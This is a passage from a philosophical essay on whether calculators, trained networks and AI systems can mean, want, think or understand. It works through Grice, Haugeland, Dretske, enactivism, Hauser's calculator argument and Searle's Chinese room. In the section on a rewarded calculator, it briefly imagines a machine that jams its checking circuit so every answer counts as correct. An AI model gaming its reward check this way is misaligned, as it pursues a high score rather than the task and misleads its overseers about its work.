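They can also reply that derived meaning has to come from something that already has meaning. A shopping list gets its meaning from a shopper who has thoughts about food, but natural selection has no thoughts. Dennett accepts that natural selection doesn't represent anything, and says that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does. But original intentionality only has to be independent of anyone's interpretation or use, and natural selection isn't a person who interprets or uses our thoughts. If natural selection gave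 our thoughts their content, the intentionality of those thoughts would be original in this sense, even though it has a history.

The more important disagreement is about whether that content is definite. Millikan agrees with Dennett that natural selection is important, but argues that missing evidence about the past does not make the past itself indefinite. What selection favoured may be vague in particular cases, but she sees no reason to think it is vague in every case.

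She also thinks Dennett is wrong to treat interpretation as more basic than design. If the marks on the visible corner of a sheet of paper match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm, we will expect the rest to match the city only if we think somebody drew a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions give us reason to expect more only if we assume that something shaped the creature to act sensibly. This seems a good reason to start from design, although it doesn't settle hard cases such as the bacteria.

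In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, Nanay (2006) questions the biology behind Dennett's argument. Elliott Sober has argued that selection removes individuals but doesn't explain why the survivors have their traits, which they owe to mutation and inheritance. If Sober is right, natural selection may not explain human intentionality in the way a programmer's design explains a computer's. Nanay notes that other philosophers reject Sober's argument for cases where selection builds up changes over many generations, so it gives a reason to doubt Dennett's argument but doesn't refute it.

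### Three devices that add

We can compare these accounts by applying them to a factory calculator, an accidental duplicate of it and a neural network that engineers trained to add. Suppose each device gives 5 for 2 + 2.

| | Factory calculator | Accidental duplicate | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | an error | not an error, as it had no designer | an error, if the engineers wanted sums |
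| Users' practice | an error, if people use it for sums | not an error until people use it for sums | an error, if people use it for sums |
| History of selection | an error, as people kept the design because it added | not an error until someone selects it for adding | an error, if training favoured sums |

Suppose lightning strikes a scrapyard and happens to assemble an exact copy of a working calculator. The copy computes the same function as the original, so it represents numbers in Cummins's sense. If lightning assembled a copy with the short circuit instead, the copy would compute *a* + *b* + 1. This would not be a fault under any of the three accounts until somebody started to use the copy, which seems right for a calculator.

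It is harder to accept for a person. Davidson (1987) imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself that comes into existence by chance. Swampman's friends would find his conversation as witty as ever, but on standard selection theories he has no beliefs at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two main replies:

- Millikan and Karen Neander argue that our intuitions about Swampman are mistaken, as it would be a mistake to think that there could be water without H₂O.
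- David Papineau argues that selection theories are about what beliefs are in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman can't refute them.

Both replies are coherent, but the first implies that two people could have the same present abilities even though only one of them has thoughts.

The network starts with random settings, so at first it might answer 7 for 2 + 2. A program compares this with the correct answer, 4, works out how a small change to each setting would affect the error, and adjusts the settings to reduce the error. After many rounds with different sums, the network adds reliably, at least for numbers like those in its examples.

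Whether training is selection depends on how strictly we use the word. Natural selection works on a population in which some variants leave more copies than others. Training usually adjusts a single network, and a calculation determines the changes. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson argues that selection doesn't require copying. It can be enough for a process to retain some things rather than others, as may happen with connections in the brain. This looser definition seems better for explaining functions, because a thing's function depends on its effects explaining why it is still there. Training meets that condition, since it keeps settings that give good answers and changes those that don't.

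The function that training gives a network may differ from the one the engineers wanted. If a mistake in the training program adds 1 to every correct answer, the network will learn to output 5 for 2 + 2, which is wrong by the engineers' standard but correct by the standard used in training. If the mistake affects only one answer in thousands, it is more plausible that training still selected the network for adding, because getting sums right explains nearly all of its settings.

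The purposes behind the training belong to the engineers, who chose the task and decided what would count as a good answer. A beaver that dives in time to escape danger may live to have young, but a network gets no comparable benefit from a correct sum.

Even so, training does more than assign meanings to a finished machine's symbols. Dretske told Dennett that people could in principle make an artefact that "acquired original intentionality", though not one that had it when first made, because it would have to learn first, as a trained network arguably has.

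Farmers bred sheepdogs for their own purposes, but a sheepdog's brain keeps track of sheep whether or not anyone observes or interprets it. A trained network's states could likewise keep their function after its engineers forgot about them. But unlike a network that only adds numbers, a sheepdog also uses what it sees to find food and avoid injury, which matter to the dog whatever the farmer wants.

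## Whether meaning something requires wanting something

A sheepdog can go hungry, and a calculator can't. Many people suspect that this difference matters to meaning. Step 1 of the argument from the calculator to AI seems to express the suspicion, since it holds that to mean something by a symbol is to use it in order to achieve something. But people who find this step plausible may have either of two claims in mind:

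- Nobody means anything by a sign unless they produce it with some aim.
- No state of a system is about anything unless something matters to that system.

The claim about signs concerns only speaker meaning. One could accept it and still hold that the pattern 0101 in an adder is about the number five because of its role or history. The claim about states would also rule this out, since nothing seems to matter to an adder.

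The verb "mean" can also express a purpose, as in "She means to win". For convenience, Grice classed it in this use with the measles spots rather than the bus bell. This use does not support step 1, because meaning to do something is not the same as meaning something by a word.

### Grice's three intentions

Grice reached his own account of meaning by rejecting simpler ones. C. L. Stevenson had suggested, roughly, that a sign means something if it tends to produce an attitude in an audience and tends to result from that attitude in a speaker. Grice objected that many people put on a tail coat when they expect to go dancing, and anyone who sees them do it can draw the right conclusion. Yet putting on the coat doesn't mean that one is going to a dance. Similarly, a calculator's display reliably produces beliefs, but that isn't enough for it to mean something.

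Grice then considered whether to mean something is to intend an audience to believe it. Someone who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder may intend the detective to believe that B is the murderer, but means nothing by the handkerchief. Requiring the audience to recognise the intention is not enough either. When Herod presents Salome with the head of St John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this, but he has openly let her know it without telling her.

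Grice based the last requirement on a comparison between a photograph and a drawing. If someone shows Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X, Mr X will become suspicious whatever he thinks the person intended, just as he would if he had found the photograph by accident. A drawing will convince him only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him, and not as a doodle. Grice concluded that the person who shows the drawing means something by it and the person who shows the photograph does not.

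University of Washington's *Grice on Meaning*, a course handout, sets out the result as three intentions that a speaker must have:

1. The audience should believe something.
2. The audience should recognise that the speaker intends this.
3. The audience should come to believe it by means of that recognition.

People can use a calculator in both of the ways Grice contrasted. If a pupil doubts that two and three make five, a teacher can enter the sum and hold up the display. This resembles the photograph, because the display would have convinced the pupil even if nobody had held it up. The cook who holds up a 5 to tell the waiter how many guests are coming is more like the person with the drawing, because the waiter learns the number only by taking the cook to be telling him something.

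| | Intends a belief | Intends the audience to recognise this | Intends the belief to depend on the recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone planting a handkerchief | yes | no | no |
| Herod with the head | yes | yes | no |
| Teacher proving a sum with a calculator | yes | yes | no |
| Cook telling the waiter about guests | yes | yes | yes |
| The calculator itself | no | no | no |

A calculator cannot intend its user to believe something, because that would require some state that concerned the user, and its registers hold only digits and operations. Meaning in this sense also requires the user to believe the calculator because they recognise an intention behind the display, but people believe it because it is reliable, as they believe a photograph.

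Grice allowed for effects other than belief. A policeman who stops a car by waving means something by the wave, while one who stops it by standing in its way does not. The effect must also be within the audience's control. Grice imagined a man who blushed whenever he heard a special grunt and recognised from it that the speaker wanted him to blush. The grunt would not mean anything, because the recognition would cause the blush without giving him a reason to blush.

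Others thought that three intentions were too few. According to a second handout from the University of Washington, the philosopher P. F. Strawson wanted to add a fourth, that the audience should recognise the speaker's intention to have the first intention recognised. Suppose the cook leaves the calculator on a table, knowing that the waiter is secretly watching and will work out what the cook wants him to believe. The waiter may believe it for that reason, but the cook has hardly told him, because the waiter doesn't know that the cook has noticed him. Any such addition requires more of a speaker, so it puts the calculator further from meaning something.

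### Adding without an audience

Suppose someone adds a column of figures on scrap paper and throws the paper away. She seems to mean something by her numerals, although nobody else will read them. Grice's defenders have several replies to this case.

Her audience may be her later self. When she writes a small 1 above the next column, she intends to add it a few seconds later, and she will add it because she recognises that she put it there as a carry. If she took it for a stray pencil stroke, she would ignore it. The mark therefore satisfies Grice's conditions.

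Grice proposed another reply in *Utterer's Meaning and Intentions* (1969). To mean something by their words, it can be enough for someone to intend that the words would have the right effect on a suitable reader, whether or not there is one. This works well for a diary or a "Keep out" sign that nobody passes, but it seems forced for sums on scrap paper, which people often scribble without considering whether anyone could follow them.

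If she adds in her head, the simplest view is that there is no speaker meaning. Her thoughts are about numbers, but she isn't using a sign to tell anyone anything. Grice explains what people mean by signs in terms of their intentions, and his analysis assumes that those intentions are about things.

This last reply is the most convincing, but it makes step 1 hard to defend as a claim about every kind of meaning. A person adding in her head usually has an aim, such as finding out what she owes. But someone lying awake may also think "two and three make five" without having any use for it, and the thought is still about two, three and five. So even if content requires that something matter to the thinker, it doesn't require each thought to serve an aim.

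### False answers and changed goals

In the 2011 discussion of Wei Dai's post about calculators, the commenter who denied that a simple program could mean something as a person does mentioned several abilities that it lacks. Two of them can serve as tests:

- Could the system work out the correct answer, take account of the situation, and give a false answer because that served its goals better?
- Could someone alter the part of the system that represents its goal, so that it pursued a different goal with the same competence?

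A person can pass the test about false answers by saying that two and three make six to get a laugh or cheat a customer. A calculator with a stuck bar also displays 6, but not because 6 is more useful to it than 5. If a shopkeeper rigged a till to add 1 to every bill, the false totals would serve the shopkeeper's own goal.

A calculator also has no goal that we could change while leaving its abilities alone. Rewiring it to subtract changes what it can do. A chess program is different, because it searches through possible moves and uses a separate rule to score the positions they lead to. If we reverse the scores, the program will use the same search to look for ways to lose.

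The chess program therefore has something like an aim. It still doesn't mean anything, in Grice's sense, by moving a knight, because it has no intention about what its opponent should believe. So the test about changing goals detects aims, not speaker meaning. The test about false answers is closer to Grice's account, since a liar has to consider what the listener will believe. But requiring speakers to pass it would be too strict, because small children can ask for milk and mean it before they can deceive anyone. The commenter offered deception and joking only as examples of what people can do with their words.

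### The bored clerk and the sleep-talker

A ticket clerk adds two fares and says "five euros." The clerk doesn't care whether the customer believes this, pays or goes home, but still means that the tickets cost five euros.

If wanting something involves caring about it, speaker meaning doesn't require wanting, though it may still require an intention. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out that people intend to do some things they don't want to do, such as exercise. It adopts a definition of intention as "choice with commitment" and explains that an intention gives an agent a problem to solve, limits which other intentions the agent can adopt, and leads the agent to track whether its attempts succeed. Even a bored clerk telling a customer a price meets this description. If the customer mishears the price as nine euros and starts counting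 out nine, the clerk will repeat it. A calculator does nothing if its user misreads a 5 as a 6, or if nobody is there to read it.

The clerk probably does want wages, but Grice counted only a speaker's primary intention as relevant to what the speaker means. If the clerk intends the customer to learn the price, and hopes that this will eventually lead to a salary, the salary is not part of what "five euros" means. The wish for wages explains why the clerk is at the window, and it would be just as good a reason to say "six euros" if the tickets cost six.

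A sleep-talker who mumbles "two and three make five" is the opposite case. The sleeper has desires and needs, and the words keep their expression meaning, but the sleeper presumably means nothing by them. Speaker meaning therefore requires an intention behind the particular utterance, not just a speaker who has aims.

The sleeper is not a counterexample to the claim about content, because things matter to people even when they are asleep. Testing the claim would require something that has contentful states but to which nothing matters, and the dispute is over whether such a thing could exist.

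### Giving a damn

Haugeland made the claim about caring in his 1979 essay *Understanding Natural Language*, where he remarked that computers don't give a damn. The phrase became closely associated with him, and *Giving a damn* (Adams and Browning, 2017) collects essays on the idea that such caring is essential to having a mind.

Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a lecture summary, retells one of Haugeland's examples. A dog frightened a woman's pet rat, which ran so far up the leg of her jeans that she had to pull them down to get it out. She did this "very sheepishly", and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", which variously suggest that someone is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating how embarrassing the incident was, and that this takes a sense of oneself as someone who can be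 embarrassed.

Language models can now translate stories like this one well, so choosing the right word is no longer good evidence that a translator has such a sense. In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), Haugeland similarly predicted that no system would understand talk about people without what he called "ego involvement". *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* objects that a system might understand ego involvement without simulating the processes behind it, or simulate those processes without being involved in anything. The example of the rat also has little bearing on arithmetic, since someone who had never been embarrassed could still understand that two and three make five.

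Haugeland was more cautious in his 1981 essay on semantic engines. He reports the intuition that a system can't mean anything unless it has a stake in its beliefs and goals, but replies that this intuition relies on picturing computers as cold and unfeeling, which is the point in dispute. If a robot seemed ambitious, affectionate and easily offended, it would be hard to dismiss it as unfeeling metal.

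In a 2006 interview, Haugeland and Pagondiotis's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland gives a more general argument that meaning requires caring. He starts from the idea that something can be about a thing only if it can be right or wrong about that thing, in a way that depends on the thing itself. For example, a scientific theory rules out some experimental results, so experiments can conflict with it. But he argues that the conflict will lead to better theories only if scientists are committed to resolving it, and that someone who "didn't give a damn" about such conflicts couldn't be a scientist. Scientists must sometimes be prepared to give up the whole theory.

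If the calculator with the stuck bar shows 6 for 2 + 3 and the user then counts five eggs, the user will want to know what went wrong. The calculator can't detect the conflict. Engineers could give it two adders and make it display "Error" whenever their results differed, but Haugeland would presumably reply that detecting a disagreement is not the same as being committed to the truth. He also held that a computer cannot refuse to run its highest-priority program, while people can decide that they ought not to do what they are told.

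However, a state can apparently be wrong even if nobody cares whether it is right. A beaver's splash is a false alarm if there is no danger, and on Millikan's account the history of such splashes explains why. The beaver doesn't need to be committed to accuracy. Haugeland leaves room for this, because he connects responsibility with a kind of original intentionality that, as far as we know, only humans have. His argument is therefore more plausible as an account of human understanding than as a condition on all content.

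Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, defends the view that care and responsibility make understanding possible, and applies it to language models. Lemelin argues against "additive" theories, which treat care as an extra that we could add to an otherwise complete understanding. Lemelin's view could be true even if some simpler states, such as the beaver's, have content without care or responsibility.

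### What it takes for something to matter

In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) proposes a condition that sounds less demanding than Haugeland's. He holds that symbols are information only if they have some relevance for the thing that manipulates them. He distinguishes what agents do with instruments from what the instruments themselves do, and he denies that computers deal with numerical information in the true sense, because people assigned the numerical meanings to the electrical impulses.

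The answer depends largely on what counts as relevance. When its battery is low, an ordinary calculator may light a warning sign and then carry on as before, so the sign is useful only to the owner. A robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery returns to its charger, so the same kind of signal changes what the machine does. If affecting what the machine does is enough for relevance, the 0010 in the calculator's register also qualifies, because it affects the result of the sum. If relevance requires that the machine be better or worse off, we need to know whether a flat battery is bad for the vacuum cleaner itself or only for the people who use it.

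The *enactive* view holds that meaning begins with living things, which have to keep themselves going. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes this self-maintenance as *autopoiesis*, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined. An autopoietic system continuously produces its own components through internal processes, as a cell does when it makes the membrane and enzymes that keep it alive. Sugar is good for a bacterium that feeds on it because the bacterium would fall apart without it. Engineers, by contrast, make and arrange a robot's parts. *From Maps to Metabolism* draws on work by Nasuto and Bishop, who write of "tin-can robotics", and concludes that nothing such a robot does gives it an interest in its own continued existence.

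On this view, adding sensors and motors would not help. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) argues that meaning would arise only in a system that regulated its interactions with its surroundings in relation to its own identity. The system would have to assess whether things were going well or badly for its survival, and act on that assessment instead of following external commands.

The enactive view has an advantage over theories based on selection. Swampman, the accidental copy of Donald Davidson, has no evolutionary history, but he needs food and water from the moment he appears. If content depends on present needs, his thoughts can already be about food. A calculator assembled by lightning would have no needs, so its symbols would have no content on this view.

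However, it is not clear that the needs have to be biological. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes an artificial agent with several needs that it must meet by finding resources. The agent predicts which actions will meet them, and a wrong prediction moves it "toward its own oblivion". It compares its options by a single measure, but calculates that measure from a model that keeps the needs separate, so plenty of one resource doesn't make up for a lack of another. The paper also holds that people can engineer autopoiesis. A defender of the enactive view could object that the programmers decided what counts as the agent's destruction, and that they could restart it from a saved copy. Still, evolution determined what counts as our destruction, and it would be strange if people's thoughts lost their content once doctors could revive the dead.

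A more serious problem is that needs explain why something matters, but not everything a thought can be about. Hunger may connect an inner state with food, but it is much harder to see how the need to stay alive gives someone a thought about the largest known prime number. The enactive view would also need an account of how people get from needs to arithmetic, which would probably draw on roles, causes and shared practices.

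*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, leaves needs out altogether. It rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality and treats all intentionality, in brains and silicon alike, as a matter of having a certain function. Its "addition man" knows multiplication because he gives correct products, whether he memorised the method, learned it from a teacher or reinvented it. The paper presents this as a competing framework, not a refutation of Searle. On this view, wanting would be irrelevant to whether a calculator means anything. But the view relies on there being a fact about which function a system has, and the calculator's workings alone did not settle whether it was adding ordinary numbers or doubled ones.

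### Meaning built from preferences

Bennett (2023), in *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, tries to make the connection between meaning and wanting mathematically precise. Bennett treats a symbol as a kind of task with three parts:

symbol = ⟨*S*, *D*, *M*⟩

Here *S* is a set of situations, which serve as signs, *D* is the set of correct decisions in those situations, and *M* is the set of rules that lead from *S* to *D*. For a customer in a bakery, *S* might include seeing "5" on the till and *D* handing over five euros, and *M* would contain the rules that lead from one to the other.

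An organism then has five parts:

organism = ⟨*v*, *e*, *s*, *n*, *f*⟩

The vocabulary *v* represents the organism's body, brain and immediate surroundings, *e* is its set of experiences, and *s* is the set of symbols that it can form by generalising from those experiences. The function *f* assigns each symbol a feeling, and *n* assigns each symbol a number for how strongly the organism prefers it. A situation means something to the organism if it is a sign of at least one symbol in *s*, because the organism can then attach feelings to the situation. If several symbols fit, the organism uses the one it prefers most.

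Bennett rebuilds Grice's analysis from these parts. An organism means a symbol by what it does if it intends another organism to interpret the situation with a roughly equivalent symbol and to recognise this intention, and intends the interpretation to depend on that recognition. Two symbols are roughly equivalent if the organisms associate similar feelings, experiences and preferences with them. Bennett concludes that language models meant nothing by their responses, because they had no feelings to drive them.

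The formalism makes the view clearer, but it doesn't prove that meaning requires feelings. Bennett defines organisms as having feelings, and defines what it is to mean something to an organism in terms of those feelings, so the conclusion follows from the definitions. The definition of a symbol also takes for granted which decisions are correct, and that is hard to establish for a calculator.

The requirement of similar feelings also looks too strong. The bored clerk feels nothing about the price of five euros, while a customer with only four may feel strongly about it, yet they understand each other perfectly. Bennett could reply that the two are similar enough in other ways, since both have felt the lack of money at some time. But that is a similarity between their lives in general, which makes it less clear that a feeling is part of the meaning of every word they exchange.

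### A parrot and a rewarded calculator

Having an aim does not seem to be enough for meaning something. A parrot that says "cracker" to get a cracker is using the sound to achieve something that matters to it. But it may have learned only that the sound brings food, just as a rat learns to press a lever, and we don't usually think the rat means anything by pressing it.

For the parrot to mean something in Grice's sense, it would have to intend its owner to recognise what it wants and to act for that reason. Evidence of this intention might include the parrot calling only when someone was listening, or trying another sound if the owner brought a nut by mistake. Without such evidence, the parrot shows that one can use a word to achieve something without meaning anything by it as a speaker. Step 1 therefore can't be a definition of speaker meaning.

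The parrot's desire may still have content, and what satisfies a desire is a useful but inconclusive clue to what the desire is about. The parrot stops calling when it gets a cracker, but it also stops when someone covers the cage. The fact that it stopped calling is therefore not enough to show that it wanted the cracker rather than the cover.

Suppose engineers give a calculator a reward for correct sums. They add a circuit that checks each answer and a counter that goes up by one when the answer is right. If the counter does nothing else, it is like the mileage counter in a car, and adding it doesn't make the calculator want anything new.

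The engineers could instead let the reward change the machine. The machine might begin by giving random answers and keep the settings that raise the counter. This would give its states a function, just as training did for the network that learned to add. Bennett allows that reward functions may simulate feelings, if we set aside what feelings are like from the inside. We have more reason to attribute such feelings to the agent with several needs than to this calculator, because a lower count doesn't threaten the calculator.

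Even calling the counter a desire wouldn't settle what the numerals mean. The checking circuit rewards the display "5" after 2 + 3, which is just as correct on the doubled reading as on the usual one. The reward would help us choose between the readings only if it depended on something outside the notation, such as whether the machine fetched five eggs or ten.

A calculator with an aim might not be aiming at correct sums. Suppose it could choose among actions according to their effect on the counter, and one of them was to jam the checking circuit so that every answer counted as right. A machine that took this option would be pursuing a high count rather than correct sums, and that aim would not explain why its "5" stands for five. The machine also doesn't intend to tell anyone anything in any of these versions.

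### Müller's circle

A more basic reason to doubt that meaning could come from wanting is that a desire for a cracker is already about crackers. If the parrot's desire gives its other states their content, we still need to explain what gives the desire its own content.

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, uses a circle of this kind to argue against the theory that the mind is a computer. Müller argues that if the symbols a computer works on already have meaning, the computing can't have given it to them. If the symbols have no meaning, the system has no beliefs, interests or desires about anything, and Müller argues that it would need some of these to acquire meaning.

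The argument for this last point starts with the word "gold". Each use of the word is causally connected to the metal, but also to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks. Following Hilary Putnam's later work, Müller holds that only a speaker's desire to refer to that particular metal can pick out the right connection. A purely syntactic machine has no such desire. When a pocket calculator shows "844$", this means something to its owner but not to the calculator. In Müller's view, even Searle concedes too much in his Chinese room argument, because the man in the room wants to learn Chinese and knows that it is a language. Müller concludes that a mind that was only a computer would need built-in meaning, and suggests that desire may be what people have and computers lack.

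But that suggestion also faces the problem of circularity. Calling desire non-computational doesn't explain why someone's desire is about gold rather than jewellers' shops. If selection or learning can explain this for desires, it could perhaps explain it directly for other states, including a machine's.

One way out, which the enactive view takes, is to start with needs instead of desires. A plant needs water without representing water, so needs can exist before anything has meaning. Another way out is to say that beliefs and desires get their content together. As Haugeland noted in the 1979 essay, we interpret people by ascribing a whole system of beliefs and desires at once. For example, we decide whether someone lying in the road is protesting about lorries or just tired partly by considering what else that person believes. If so, desire might be necessary for belief although neither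 comes first, just as nobody can buy anything unless somebody sells it.

Müller's circle counts against wanting as the source of all content, but it doesn't show that there could be content without wanting. The case for the weaker claim, that content requires wanting, is still incomplete. The idle sum in a sleepless person's mind shows that a thought can have content without serving an aim, and selection seems able to make a state correct or incorrect without anyone caring which it is. Content does seem to require some standard by which a state can be right or wrong. Aims can provide one, but perhaps needs, a history of selection or a shared practice can too.

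The circle is not a problem for speaker meaning, because Grice's analysis already assumes that intentions are about things. Step 1 is therefore defensible if we revise it to say that a speaker means something by a sign only if the speaker produces it with a communicative intention. The intended audience may be imaginary or the speaker's own later self. A bored clerk meets this condition, but a sleep-talker, a lever-pressing parrot and a calculator do not. So the calculator, as a speaker, means nothing by its 5, though the 5 may still have meaning and the states that produce it may still have content.

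## Whether calculating is thinking or understanding

People often think without telling anyone anything, so a calculator that means nothing by its 5 as a speaker might still be thinking when it works out the sum. Hauser argued that it is, in a paper first read at a philosophy conference in Chicago in 1991. The argument concerns a pocket calculator called Cal:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
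3. So Cal thinks.

Most people reject the conclusion, yet both premises look obvious. Doing sums is a standard example of thinking, and people commonly describe calculators as adding and dividing. The conclusion follows if "calculate" means the same in both premises, so critics tend to reply that Cal calculates only in a manner of speaking, because it lacks something that real calculating requires. Besides the causal contact that Dretske asked for, Hauser considers whether Cal lacks consciousness, autonomy or unity. He insists that a standard that excludes Cal must not also exclude people, or leave us unable to tell whether other people think.

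### Consciousness, autonomy and unity

According to the objection from consciousness, nothing really calculates unless it consciously experiences calculating. Hauser replies that nobody can check whether anyone or anything else is conscious. If we relied on consciousness to decide what thinks, we would have to doubt that other people think. We don't doubt that they do, so we must be relying on something else.

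Searle had already rejected this kind of reply. For him, the problem is what we attribute to other people when we say they have mental states, not how we know that they have them. This seems right. People recognised measles by its spots long before anyone knew about viruses, but measles is an infection, not a set of spots. Similarly, we may judge by behaviour that someone is thinking even if thinking requires consciousness. Hauser can still fairly ask why we should believe that calculating requires consciousness.

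The objection from autonomy is that computers have no will of their own and can only do what we tell them. Hauser asks how we know that people are any different. We can check only ourselves by introspection, and it is hard to see how we could know even our own case without it. The computer scientist William Rapaport, commenting on Hauser's paper, adds that calculators can do things their makers never explicitly programmed. On many models, if you enter 2, press × and then press = repeatedly, the display shows 4, 8, 16 and so on, although the manual often doesn't mention this. But something can surprise its designers without having a will, as a bridge does if it sways unexpectedly in the wind. A better reply to the objection is that a clerk who adds up bills only because the manager insists is still adding.

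Hauser takes more seriously the objection from unity, which is that a mind has many connected abilities, whereas calculating is the only thing Cal does that resembles thinking. Hauser answers with the example of a laptop called Sparky, programmed to follow exactly the same procedure as Cal. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't, just because Sparky can also run other programs. Anyone who thinks that other abilities matter has to explain which ones, how many, and why. Hauser adds that Cal's procedure needn't be the one people normally use. It is enough that a person could work through the same steps by hand and would be calculating if they did.

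As Rapaport points out, the laptop is not an ideal test, because its other programs have nothing to do with its sums. Sparky's word processor, for example, makes no use of its calculator, whereas a person uses the same knowledge of numbers to add, count change and notice a mistake on a bill.

### A weak and a strong sense of "thinking"

In *Because mere calculating isn't thinking* (1993), Rapaport distinguishes two senses of "thinking". Something thinks in the weak sense if it has at least one mental ability, and in the strong sense if it has most or all of them, roughly enough to pass the Turing test, in which a computer tries to convince people in a typed conversation that it is a person. Rapaport accepts Hauser's argument in the weak sense, but finds the conclusion no more astounding than the claim that thermostats have beliefs. In the strong sense, calculating is not thinking, because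 the ability to do arithmetic is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing the test. To think in this sense, Cal would need, among other things, a fuller theory of arithmetic and the ability to set its own problems and interpret its own answers.

Rapaport also asks how little a thing could do and still think, even weakly. Hauser's reasoning seems to cover a machine that can only add, and perhaps one that can only add 2 and 3. Rapaport then considers a card with the problem printed on the front and the answer on the back, and a slip of paper that reads "2 + 3 = 5". He suspects that the boundary lies between devices that carry out a program and things that merely record a result, but isn't sure.

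The line could arguably be drawn earlier. In *Computationalism*, Dietrich (1990) denies that a device multiplies if it only looks up answers in a stored table, as the calculators in Yudkowsky's parable do. By this standard, a machine that can only produce 5 from 2 and 3 isn't adding, because it has no method that would work for other sums. This seems a better boundary than Rapaport's, which would include a doorbell that displayed "2 + 3 = 5" whenever someone pressed it.

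In his rejoinder, Hauser denies that "thinking" has two senses. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. Similarly, a person has far more mental abilities than Cal, but this is no reason to think that "thinking" means something different for each. Hauser's cat knows where her food bowl is and often wants to go out, yet she could never pass the Turing test. If we use that test to deny that Cal thinks, we must deny that the cat thinks too. Hauser also denies that his conclusion is dull, because Searle and Dretske hold that a calculator has no mental abilities.

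Hauser is right that a difference of degree doesn't create a second sense of "thinking". But the argument may still fail if "calculating" has two senses. A turnstile and a child can both count the visitors to a museum. The child is thinking, but few people would conclude that the turnstile is too. If calculating only means reaching the answer by a suitable procedure, then Cal calculates, but it isn't obvious that all calculating is thinking. If it also requires some idea of what one is doing, then calculating is thinking, but it isn't obvious that Cal calculates.

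Hauser could point out that a person who works through Cal's steps by hand is surely thinking, but that person need not be thinking about a sum. In *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, Rapaport (2015) recalls having to teach students to use a spreadsheet when he had never used one himself. A teaching assistant told him to enter numbers in two cells and a formula in a third. He was thinking about cells and keys as he followed the instructions, and learned only afterwards that he had been adding. Rapaport concludes that people and machines can add without understanding that they are adding.

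### Searle's Chinese room

Searle's Chinese room takes this kind of ignorance much further. His target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People asked whether he ate it will say no, although the story doesn't say so. The program could also answer such questions, using stored information about restaurants. Searle uses *strong AI* for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands such stories, and that its program explains how people understand them.

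The thought experiment goes as follows:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, the first batch contains the background information, the second is a story and the third consists of questions about it. The symbols he hands back are the answers, and the rules are the program.
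5. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

Searle also receives stories and questions in English, and answers them in the ordinary way. The two sets of answers look equally good to the people outside, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer would do in running the program, he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

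Searle allows that understanding comes in degrees. He understands stories in English, less well in French, still less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. But his car and his adding machine "understand nothing: they are not in that line of business". People may say that an adding machine knows how to add but not how to divide. Searle thinks they talk this way because tools are extensions of our purposes, so it is natural to describe them as if they had minds. In his view, the computer that answers questions about hamburgers, like the adding machine, understands nothing.

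Searle treats it as a fact, without argument, that adding machines have no beliefs, and says that any theory which implies otherwise is false. He grants his own machine "calculating capacities, but no intentionality". This suggests that he could accept Hauser's premise that Cal calculates and reject the premise that calculating is thinking, although Hauser reads him as denying that calculators really calculate.

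A calculator lacks aims and, on most views, understanding, so we can't tell from it whether the lack of aims explains the lack of understanding. The room helps here because the man in it has aims. He understands his instructions and intends to follow them, and Müller points out that he wants to learn Chinese. Even if he cared a great deal about handing back the right symbols, for instance because his release depended on it, the Chinese word for "hamburger" would still be only a shape to him.

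Having aims is therefore not enough for understanding particular symbols, even when the symbols are used to achieve those aims. The man's aims would help only if they involved what the symbols stand for, as they might if he were hungry and learned which symbol would bring him a hamburger. For the same reason, giving a calculator a goal would not by itself make it understand "5".

### The systems reply

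Many critics accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say he is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. According to this *systems reply*, the whole system understands Chinese.

Dyer supports the reply with a version of the room that does addition. In it, people on a football field replace the components of a calculator's adding circuit, one person for each component. A raised hand stands for 1 and a lowered hand for 0, and each person raises or lowers a hand according to what their neighbours do. None of them knows what the field is computing, but the field still adds two numbers.

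The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich with a similar scene and nearly the opposite moral. In a stadium, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing on the results. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

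Dyer and the hero could both be right. The field can add without anybody understanding the sum, and we can check that it has by reading the hands as binary digits. But a correct translation doesn't settle whether the stadium understood Portuguese. Dyer's example shows that a system can do something that none of its parts knows about, but not that the system understands what it does.

Searle answers the systems reply by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outside the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. Searle argues that the system therefore doesn't understand either.

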